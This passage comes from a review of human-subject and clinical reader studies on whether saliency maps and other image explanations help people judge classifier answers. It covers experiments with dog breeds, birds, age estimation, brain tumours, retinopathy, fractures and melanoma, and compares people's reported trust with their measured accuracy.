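| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neither Grad-CAM nor Extremal Perturbation maps helped people significantly more than the placebo, while nearest neighbours helped significantly more than both Grad-CAM and the placebo. On dogs, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or nearest neighbours did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score. Every group that judged dogs scored below the 67% they would have got by rejecting every answer.

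The results for unaltered pictures, half of which had right labels, show how often people agreed in each case:

| | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Placebo map | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
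| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

Grad-CAM slightly increased agreement with both right and wrong labels. Extremal Perturbation on dog images comes closest to the invented example, raising agreement by 4 points for right labels and 9 for wrong ones. The most dangerous errors are those the classifier makes with high confidence. On dog images, people rejected only 26% of these wrong labels without maps, 20% with Grad-CAM and 15% with Extremal Perturbation.

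Nguyen and colleagues examined individual pictures to find out why. On misclassified dogs, the real maps often highlighted the whole face, which made the wrong breed seem plausible. When the classifier labelled an Eskimo dog as a malamute, for example, the highlighted face seemed to support that label, but it would have supported the correct one equally well. The placebo maps tended to cover the whole body or mark something irrelevant, and people who saw them rejected more labels, both right and wrong. They therefore caught more errors on dogs, but this seems to reflect a general reluctance to accept labels rather than insight into the classifier.

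Nearest neighbours helped on ImageNet because people could compare them with the photograph. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the three lorikeets shown as neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. With dogs, the neighbours often belonged to a nearly identical breed, and most lay people couldn't see the difference.

Extra information also made people more likely to accept wrong labels for the adversarial dogs. The published averages imply that people shown only a confidence score rejected about 68% of these labels, compared with about 65% for people shown Grad-CAM and 59% for people shown Extremal Perturbation.

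### The same people with a more typical mix of pictures

Because the test contained far more errors than the classifier usually makes, Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on the original collections. They grouped the unaltered pictures by the classifier's confidence and by whether its label was right, and weighted each group by how common it is. For comparison, they calculated the accuracy of an automatic rule that accepts a label if the confidence score exceeds a threshold.

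On dogs, people shown nearest neighbours went from second worst to best, with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the automatic rule. People who saw only the confidence score, or the score with a heatmap, were less accurate than the rule. The formula produces this reversal because about 71% of the dog pictures in the original collection have a correct label with high confidence, and people shown nearest neighbours accepted 97% of such labels, compared with 87% for people shown only the confidence score. People shown nearest neighbours were also more willing to accept wrong labels, but this mattered less because wrong labels were rarer.

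On ImageNet, the automatic rule reached 80.8%. People reached an estimated 84.8% with only the confidence score, and were about 6 to 8 points above the rule with heatmaps. The placebo falls within the same range as the heatmaps, so at least part of their apparent modest benefit can't come from information about the classifier. Perhaps any map that marks the main object makes people more comfortable accepting an obviously right label.

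The team repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who knew the methods well. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, compared with 72.6% for the lay Grad-CAM group, and the six who used nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%. This is only weak evidence that experts have no special advantage with maps, because there were so few experts and none worked without an explanation.

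### Four maps and no names

A participant who knows dogs can judge a label without looking at the map. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this by hiding the class names. They ran 19 studies with 950 online workers, 50 per study, using ImageNet photographs and pictures of 200 bird species. Two of the four methods they tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that scores small patches of a picture for each class and adds up the scores to reach its answer, and its heatmaps show these scores directly. The other two methods explain an answer by matching parts of the picture to patches from training pictures.

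In the agreement task, workers saw a photograph with the explanation for the model's unnamed answer and rated how confident they were that the answer was right. The team counted each rating as acceptance or rejection. For the heatmaps, the results were these:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
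| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

With the two patch-matching methods, workers accepted 53.6% and 62.8% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues attribute these rates to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to believe a model even when it is wrong. The experiment can't establish that the explanations were responsible, because it had no group without them. Such a group would have seen only a photograph and an unnamed answer, which would have left them nothing to judge. Some workers may have assumed that a model is usually right. The results show that the heatmaps did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For Grad-CAM on birds, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differed by only 5 percentage points.

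*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to ratings of this kind because people differ widely when putting a number on a vague idea. The main test in *HIVE*, the distinction task, avoids much of this problem by asking for a choice. Workers saw one photograph with four heatmaps, each for a different unnamed class, and were asked to pick the map for the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

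On bird images, workers with Grad-CAM chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% of the time, close to guessing, when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 45.6% and 32.0%. On ImageNet, they were 51.2% and 30.0% with Grad-CAM, and 38.4% and 26.0% with BagNet.

The team also asked workers which of the four classes the model had chosen. With Grad-CAM, workers identified the model's choice for 53.6% of the misclassified birds but the correct class for only 26.4%. The maps thus contained a fair amount of information about the model's answer but almost none about the correct one. This also explains much of the workers' high score when the model was right, since someone who always picked the model's choice would be correct exactly when the model was and would never detect an error.

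Some ImageNet workers also learned the object's true name. Their accuracy when the model was right fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that knowing the name led people to favour maps that covered the object neatly, which is a poor guide to whether a map belongs to the correct class.

### Guessing ages with real and false maps

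When the model's answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards it instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. The model was about as good at this as people, coming closer to the true age than earlier human guesses for 46.9% of the pictures.

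Some workers guessed on their own, some saw the model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a saliency map. The team used three kinds of map, always with predictions from the same sound model:

- The real maps came from that model, through Integrated Gradients. They mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the mouth and nose.
- The distorted maps came from another model, trained on pictures in which the brightness of the background depended on the person's age. They often highlighted the background as well as the face.
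- The random maps were coloured patches near the edge of the picture, made without any model.

Workers with maps had a short guide to reading them and instructions to consider them. The average errors were as follows:

| | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10.0 |
| Model alone | 8.5 |
| People with the prediction | 8.4 |
| With the prediction and real maps | 8.0 |
| With the prediction and distorted maps | 8.5 |
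| With the prediction and random maps | 8.7 |

The prediction improved people's guesses, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Each condition had about 83 people, enough for a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference. The real maps lowered the average error by 0.4 years, but the experiment could have missed a benefit that small.

Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction. False maps did not significantly increase that distance, even when the prediction was inaccurate. People rated the random maps only slightly less reasonable than the real ones. Some noticed the problem but followed the model anyway. One wrote that the model was poor at recognizing faces but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

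It was reasonable for participants to ignore the false maps in this experiment, because the predictions came from a sound model and participants had seen a description of how well it performed. Two other groups saw false maps without that description, and its absence did not significantly change the maps' effect. If the same maps had come with predictions from the model that relied on the background, they would have been a warning, and these results suggest that many people would not have acted on it.

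On pictures that people usually judged accurately and the model did not, seeing the model's prediction tended to make guesses worse, and the real maps did not prevent this. A simpler display, which showed the model's top three guesses as a range such as 27 to 29, did somewhat better. Workers who saw it also had an average error of 8.0 years, and the harm on these pictures was not statistically significant. The average error was also 8.0 years when the model was introduced as a fallible teammate called Pat, although Pat's name and picture contained no information about how the model worked.

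Among people who did not see the prediction, only a summary of the maps helped. The researchers looked through 200 maps, noted which parts of the face were marked most often, and told another group to concentrate on the areas around the eyes and on lines. This group improved by 1.2 years over people guessing alone, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw the prediction. Individual maps without the prediction had only small effects that were not significant. Like the lessons in the category-learning experiments, the summary taught people where to look. It helped them judge the face themselves, whereas a map beside a prediction had to help them judge the model's answer.

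### Difficult cases

Müller found that in image-focused tasks, but not in AI-focused ones, maps usually helped only when the model was right. This would happen if maps shown beside a label mainly make people more willing to accept the label.

Maps can also make people more wary in some cases. Müller's review includes a 2023 experiment by Cau and colleagues on decisions under different levels of uncertainty. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) compared tasks of different difficulty and distinguished reliance (depending on an AI system) from compliance (accepting its answers). In the harder task, merely displaying heatmaps lowered trust, while maps that were easier to interpret raised it. Lower trust helps only if people reject more wrong answers, and higher trust only if they accept more right ones, but the placebo group in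 the dog experiment rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

A small dermatology experiment hints at the better outcome, higher accuracy without more agreement with the model. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each as either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of the photographs. All participants saw which clinical features, or "concepts", the model had detected, such as "plaque" or "scale", and could change these to see how the model's diagnosis changed. One group also saw saliency maps.

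The group with maps diagnosed 81.7% of the photographs correctly, compared with 75% for the group without them. This result is encouraging but far too small to rely on. The difference was not significant even by a test that considers only an improvement (one-tailed p = 0.09), and if the groups were equal in size, it amounts to four more correct diagnoses out of 60. Agreement with the model was 80.0% with maps and 81.7% without (p = 0.59), so the apparent gain did not come from people following the model more often.

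Furby and colleagues also had 104 lay people play blackjack with advice from one of two models. Among players who could adjust the concepts but chose not to, those with the less accurate model made the right move 83.5% of the time with maps and 75.7% without. Those with the more accurate model did so 83.4% of the time with maps and 86.6% without. The study had about 13 people in each of its eight conditions, and these subgroups were smaller, so the difference in the maps' effect between the two models may be due to chance.

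Letting people select the parts of a picture that the model should focus on has not clearly helped either. In an earlier study described by Furby and colleagues, participants who could do this labelled 72.68% of the pictures correctly, compared with 73.57% for those who received fixed predictions. Participants often agreed with the model whether or not it was right.

### Highlights that people can check

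Müller discusses Fok and Weld's suggestion that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. Highlighting a dog's face doesn't let someone verify the breed if they can't tell an Eskimo dog from a malamute, whereas highlighting a line on a scanned page can let users check the answer by reading the line.

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that answers questions about documents in a way that makes this kind of check possible. The model first produces a heatmap of the parts of the page relevant to the question. It then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and finally reads the answer from the box alone. Asked which university a page named, the model drew the box around "Vanderbilt University" and returned those words.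 The answer depends on what is in the box, whereas Grad-CAM is applied after a model has answered.

In a test with 17 participants, people reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones and could work out correct answers from the explanations alone. They also reported that the explanations helped them verify answers without making them trust the model blindly. The highlighted box covered on average 70% of the true answer's location when the model was right and 13% when it was wrong, so a reader could often see that the box was in the wrong place. But 17 people are too few to measure how much the boxes add to what a careful reader would notice from the page and the answer.

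Making answers checkable in this way also makes the model less accurate. On a large collection of documents, the version that reads from a cropped box answered 61% of the questions correctly, while a conventional model that sees the whole page at a finer resolution answered 80% correctly. A user who accepted every answer would do much better with the conventional model, so the highlights are worth using only if people catch and correct enough of the additional errors.

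## Reader studies with doctors

In medicine, the person who accepts or rejects a model's answer is usually a trained specialist. Medical researchers test diagnostic aids in reader studies, in which clinicians "read" a set of scans for which the researchers already know the correct diagnosis, for example from a laboratory examination of the tumour. A reader study of saliency maps needs three conditions. Clinicians judge cases unaided, with the model's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and a map. If $A$ stands for their accuracy in each condition, then

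$$A_{\text{AI+map}} - A_{\text{unaided}} = (A_{\text{AI}} - A_{\text{unaided}}) + (A_{\text{AI+map}} - A_{\text{AI}})$$

The benefit of knowing the model's diagnosis is $A_{\text{AI}} - A_{\text{unaided}}$, and the benefit of adding the map is $A_{\text{AI+map}} - A_{\text{AI}}$. A study that never shows doctors the diagnosis without the map can report only the sum of these two benefits.

Overall accuracy can also hide opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the clinician identifies as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the clinician identifies as healthy. A map that draws attention to suspicious spots could raise sensitivity and lower specificity.

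### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, used all three conditions. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, to judge MRI scans of 25 patients with gliomas, a type of brain tumour. For each scan, the surgeon decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower-grade glioma. The grade helps surgeons decide whether to operate aggressively, take a biopsy or wait.

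The model graded 22 of the 25 tumours correctly (88%). The team chose SmoothGrad to explain the model's grades because it did best of 16 attribution methods in a computational test of faithfulness. Surgeons first graded each scan without the model's help. They then saw the model's grade and could revise their answer. Finally, they saw the SmoothGrad map, laid over the scan in a video they could move through slice by slice, and could revise their answer again.

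The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's grade, and 88.5% with the grade and the map. The model's grade made a significant difference (p = 0.002), but the map did not (p = 0.35). Even with both, the surgeons were not significantly more accurate than the model alone.

Jin and colleagues also counted how often the surgeon and the model were each right. Their counts give these accuracies for all decisions pooled:

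| | Unaided | With the model's grade | With the grade and the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 decisions) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

The model's grade improved surgeons' answers where the model was right and worsened them where it was wrong. The map barely changed their accuracy in either case. After seeing the grade, surgeons changed 44 answers, always to match the model's grade, and 36 of these changes were corrections. After seeing the map, they changed only 13, nine for the better and four for the worse.

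In their systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) summarize this last result by saying that 31% of the changes prompted by explanations were incorrect. The percentage is right (four of 13), but 13 changes are too few to estimate a rate, and the other nine were improvements. The counts are more informative about whether maps expose the model's mistakes. Before seeing the maps, surgeons had the same wrong answer as the model in 47 decisions. After seeing them, they corrected three of these and adopted the model's wrong answer in two other decisions.

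The map always came last, so some of the 13 changes may have come from a third look at the scan. But surgeons who had already answered twice may also have been reluctant to change their minds. The team also based its sample size on the effect of the model's grade, which was large in a pilot study with six residents. A large benefit from the maps is therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out a small one.

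Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the surgeons having little basis for judging whether the model was mistaken, because the maps gave no explicit reasons and did not describe clinical features. Many surgeons also had little interest in the maps. When asked before each map appeared whether they wanted to see it, 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of their scans. Surgeons were more likely to want a map when they disagreed with the model, which is when a useful map could have made the most difference.

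Surgeons rated how closely each highlighted area matched their own judgement, and the ratings averaged 6.1 out of 10. The model sometimes graded a tumour wrongly even when surgeons found its map plausible. The map for one wrongly graded tumour averaged 6.7, while the map for a correctly graded one averaged 3.1. The researchers picked these two examples to illustrate the contrast, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

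### Sick and healthy eyes

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors screen for it with photographs of the back of the eye. Müller cites a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues in which saliency maps helped doctors recognize retinopathy in patients who had it but led to false diagnoses in patients who didn't.

The balance between these effects depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people in a screening programme have retinopathy, and that maps raise sensitivity from 80% to 85% but lower specificity from 95% to 93%. Doctors would then find five more sick people and wrongly diagnose 18 more healthy ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary examination.

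Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested boxes instead of heatmaps for early retinopathy. Their model is a variant of BagNet, the patch-scoring network from the *HIVE* experiments, and scores each patch of the photograph for evidence of disease. Training minimizes

$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda \sum_{i,j,c} |A_{ij}^c|$$

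where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $A_{ij}^c$ is the evidence for class $c$ at position $(i,j)$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term penalizes all evidence, for or against a class, so the network learns to keep most patches near zero and rely on a few. Doctors saw up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence of disease.

Unlike Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad maps, these boxes come directly from the scores the model uses to reach its answer. More than nine in ten contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with about two in three of the boxes the team derived from Guided Backpropagation on a conventional network. A good result with these boxes therefore doesn't show that ordinary heatmaps would work as well.

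Six ophthalmologists took part, three of whom were authors of the study. In each condition they judged 60 photographs: 20 of healthy eyes, 20 with mild retinopathy and 20 with moderate retinopathy. The team selected the photographs so that the model was right on 75% of them.

| | Unaided | With the model's answer | With the answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
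| Accuracy, mild retinopathy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

These were hard cases. A doctor who diagnosed retinopathy in every photograph would have scored 67%, higher than the ophthalmologists scored unaided. As in the neurosurgeon study, most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer, and the boxes added less than three points overall.

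Djoumessi and colleagues emphasize the result for mild retinopathy, where doctors did significantly better than unaided only when they had the boxes. But this compares having both the answer and the boxes to having no help. In the direct comparison between the answer with boxes and the answer alone, the difference of nearly 12 points was not significant (p = 0.13). The result is promising but needs a larger study.

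The changes resemble those in Sayres and colleagues' study. With boxes, doctors found more mild disease and correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy eyes, although the second change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86). An additional check suggests how accurate highlighting could still cause false diagnoses. Two clinicians examined 30 photographs in which the model had confidently but wrongly reported retinopathy. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities of the kind seen in retinopathy, but too few or too mild to justify the diagnosis. A doctor who concentrates on the boxes may find something suspicious in each one and give too little weight to the healthy areas outside them.

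The clearest benefit was speed. Doctors took about a quarter less time per photograph with boxes than with the model's answer alone (p < 0.0001). Practice may have contributed if they completed the three conditions in the order of the table, but they were no faster in the second condition than in the first. Their accuracy on photographs that the model misclassified did not change significantly, though with 15 such photographs and six doctors, the study could have missed a moderate drop.

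### A heatmap before the diagnosis

In the studies of neurosurgeons and ophthalmologists, doctors who saw a map also knew the model's answer. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, instead showed the heatmap before the model's answer. Their participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays and, in some hospitals, also report on them. Each participant judged three examinations drawn at random from a set of 21 arm and hand X-ray examinations.

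Participants first decided without help whether an image showed an abnormality such as a fracture. They decided again after seeing a heatmap, and a third time after seeing the model's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The researchers deliberately used a model that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

| Accuracy | No AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
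|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Students | 49.9% | 45.6% | 54.3% |
| Qualified radiographers | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

On average, the heatmaps barely changed readers' accuracy, even when the model was right. When readers then saw the model's diagnosis, their accuracy rose by 13 points on the examinations the model got right. Students said they had changed their minds after 23.5% of the heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers, and the students' accuracy fell.

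For examinations that did show an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after participants saw the heatmap (p = 0.015), then rose above its initial level once they saw the diagnosis. Rainey and colleagues report two sets of averages, one with a fall of about four points and the other with a fall of about eight. They conclude that the heatmaps were detrimental in these cases.

A heatmap shown without the model's answer is ambiguous, because a bright patch on the wrist could have led the model to answer either "abnormal" or "normal". Participants who took every bright patch as a sign of a fracture would have misread many of the maps. Chu and colleagues' age-guessing experiment also found little benefit from individual maps shown without the prediction.

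The design can't show what a heatmap adds to a diagnosis, because everyone who saw the diagnosis had already seen the heatmap. The comparison between the two is also uneven. Participants judged one image at a time with the heatmaps but the whole examination with the diagnosis, and a fracture may be visible in only one of the images. More than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, which may partly explain their low accuracy throughout.

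### Protection from a biased model

Ud Din and colleagues note that regulators increasingly require explanations as a safety measure. The assumption is that doctors will disregard a faulty model's advice if they can see what the model relied on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with a deliberately biased model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023).

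Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states completed the survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine vignettes, short case descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Accuracy was the share of these assessments that were correct.

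Jabbour and colleagues used two vignettes without AI input to measure each clinician's baseline. They then showed six AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from the biased one, and randomly assigned which clinicians would also see image-based explanations. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, there were 226 clinicians in the group with explanations and 231 in the group without. Since both groups saw the AI predictions, comparing them isolates the effect of the explanations.

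According to a summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, doctors' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. That gain includes the benefit of the predictions as well as any benefit of the explanations. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not reduce the harm.

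The result is harder to dismiss than most in this field because the study was randomized and had 457 participants. The study also resembles ordinary clinical work more closely than the experiments with planted faults. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues asked students about the classifier. The clinicians also saw only six predictions, not all of them biased, so they had little chance to notice that the model kept making the same kind of mistake.

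Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found a similar result with mammograms, in a study that Ud Din and colleagues discuss but exclude from their main analysis. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps combined with numerical information reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. The explanations were designed by hand, so the study shows how radiologists respond to a highlighted area, but not whether maps computed from a real model would contain signs that a suggestion is wrong.

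In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Prinster and colleagues also used marked regions instead of heatmaps. They compared local explanations, which point to part of a chest X-ray, with global explanations, which refer to similar earlier cases. Doctors were more accurate with local explanations than with global ones when the AI's advice was right, but not when it was wrong. This fits Müller's finding that maps in image-focused tasks usually help only when the model is right. But because the study compared two kinds of explanation with each other, it can't show what either adds to the advice alone.

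### Ratings and measured accuracy

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, 37 of them with heatmaps or other attribution methods. For the studies that measured an outcome directly, they recorded whether explanations had a good effect:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | None or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
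| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 5 |
| Practical usefulness, mostly as rated by clinicians | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

By this count, explanations improve diagnosis almost as often as they improve trust, but the count doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model's answer. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result for diagnosis, although 5.2 of the 6 points came from the model's grade alone. Other positive results may have the same problem.

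The difference between ratings and performance is clearer in the better studies. The reviewers assessed each study on five methodological criteria and counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They rated 31 studies as high risk and only eight as low risk. Two of the eight asked clinicians for their opinion of heatmaps. In one, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays highly for understandability and trust. In the other, 31 geneticists were satisfied with maps of patients' faces.

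Three other low-risk studies measured what clinicians did with heatmaps or similar displays, and none found that the displays improved diagnosis. One was the neurosurgeon study. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed help, from the model's confidence to maps of the tumour's location. They were most accurate with the simplest version, which gave the AI's output without explanations. In the third, 45 emergency physicians used a model with Grad-CAM maps during routine work with COVID-19 patients. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so neither the model's answer nor the map had a measurable effect.

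The studies that found heatmaps improved accuracy were mostly the smaller ones. Two of them, both before-and-after comparisons, had nine and four clinicians. But another small study, of 16 orthopaedists, found no improvement when the researchers added coloured maps to the model's predictions. Under the reviewers' rule, a "high risk of bias" rating also partly reflects a study's size, and three low-risk studies are too few to settle the question for every disease and type of scan.

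High ratings may partly reflect overconfidence. In another low-risk study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of explanation. Ratings can also fall while performance improves. In Rainey and colleagues' study, radiographers and students reported 0.7 points less trust in AI at the end than at the beginning, on a scale from 0 to 5, even though the AI feedback as a whole had raised their accuracy. The neurosurgeons' trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw the model's test results, and was 6.6 after they used the model with maps on 25 scans, so the increase seems to have come from the evidence of accuracy, not from the maps.

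Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations that show comparable or altered cases, or that use clinical concepts, more promising than heatmaps, but the evidence they cite is uneven. The largest study they cite found that people preferred altered images to LIME and LRP maps, but its 118 participants were not medical experts. The two studies that reported better protection against wrong AI advice had 10 and 16 clinicians. Both presented the evidence in a way that made clinicians compare cases or weigh arguments for and against a diagnosis, so the benefit may have come as much from this extra deliberation as from the content of the explanations.

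Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. Besides the emergency department study, these included a test at three centres, where a system for grading narrowed neck arteries did improve diagnosis. None of the 51 measured whether patients' health improved.

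## Questionnaires on trust and confidence set against performance

In some studies, people rated explanations highly even though the explanations did not improve their accuracy. Such results are the basis for the claim that heatmaps make people more confident without making them more accurate. Testing this claim requires separating four things that researchers measure with ratings.

Confidence is how sure people are of their own answer, and researchers usually ask for it after each answer. Trust is about the model, either a single answer or the system as a whole. Satisfaction is about the explanation, for example whether it seems complete. To measure preference, researchers ask people to rank several maps of the same picture or choose one. This doesn't show whether any of the maps is useful, since one will come first even if none is.

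Standard questionnaires don't separate trust in an explanation from trust in the model. Someone could trust a saliency map because it exposes a bad model, and so trust the model less. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which has eight statements that people agree or disagree with. One is about whether the explanation has enough detail, and another is about whether it lets the user know how trustworthy the model is. The study also adapted a scale for trust in automation, with items such as "I can trust this explanation."

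### Which network seems more reliable

For an early study in their Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 Mechanical Turk workers to compare two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 is more accurate, scoring 79.09 to AlexNet's 69.20 on a scale of 0 to 100. Workers saw a map from each network for pictures that both had labelled correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. Ratings ran from +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable) through 0 (equally reliable) to −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable).

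VGG-16's average score was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which adds the fine detail of Guided Backpropagation to the Grad-CAM map. The test had no group without maps, but such a group would have seen two identical answers and had no reason to favour either network. The test was better than most rating studies because the researchers knew which network deserved more trust, but they used only one pair of networks. If VGG-16 produces tidier maps, workers would have favoured it for that reason, and they would also favour a worse network with tidy maps.

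In another test, 43 workers saw maps of pictures that contained two kinds of object and had to say which of the two each map was for. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Workers were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53.33% with Deconvolution, an older gradient method. Combining either method with Grad-CAM raised this to 61.23%. Selvaraju and colleagues remarked that Guided Backpropagation looks better than Deconvolution, even though people identified fewer objects with it.

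### Diagnosing melanoma

The best support for the claim comes from a study of skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from nevi, or ordinary moles, in magnified photographs. The study's model was trained on 3,611 photographs on which 14 dermatologists had marked and named the relevant features. It predicts which features are present, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features typical of melanoma.

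Clinicians first worked unaided, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis, an explanation and a rating of the model's certainty. The explanation named the features the model had detected and outlined their locations in white. The team chose this format because ordinary heatmaps leave the doctor to guess what in the highlighted area mattered. The clinicians saw the text, outlines and certainty rating together, so the results can't show what effect a heatmap alone would have had.

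The clinicians' unaided balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 66.2%. The table gives the results for the other two phases. The averages for confidence and trust combine the published figures for cases where the model was certain and cases where it was not.

| | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
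| Confidence in own diagnosis | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the model | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Agreement with the model | 77.1% | 79.5% |

The model's diagnosis significantly improved accuracy, but the explanation did not improve it further (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Confidence and trust rose significantly (p < 0.0001). Agreement with the model also rose significantly (p = 0.009), but the rise in agreement with its wrong answers was not significant.

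Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, but the averages in the table rose by only about 3.5% each. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change in each rating, which gives extra weight to low ratings that go up. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 8 to 6, the average percentage change is +37.5%, even though the average rating stays at 5.

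Clinicians' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the model than on the model's stated certainty. Trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. It averaged 6.95 when the model was certain and 6.96 when it was uncertain, even though a warning that the model might be wrong is a good reason to trust an answer less.

The order of the phases may also have contributed. Every clinician saw the explanations last, for photographs they had already judged with the model's diagnosis. People may feel more confident in an answer the second time they give it.

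The group's next study found that explanations did improve accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, note that the earlier findings on confidence and trust came from subjective ratings, and that participants' biases and wish to meet expectations can influence such ratings. In the new study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 photographs while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. They used an improved version of the model, first with only its diagnosis and then with explanations.

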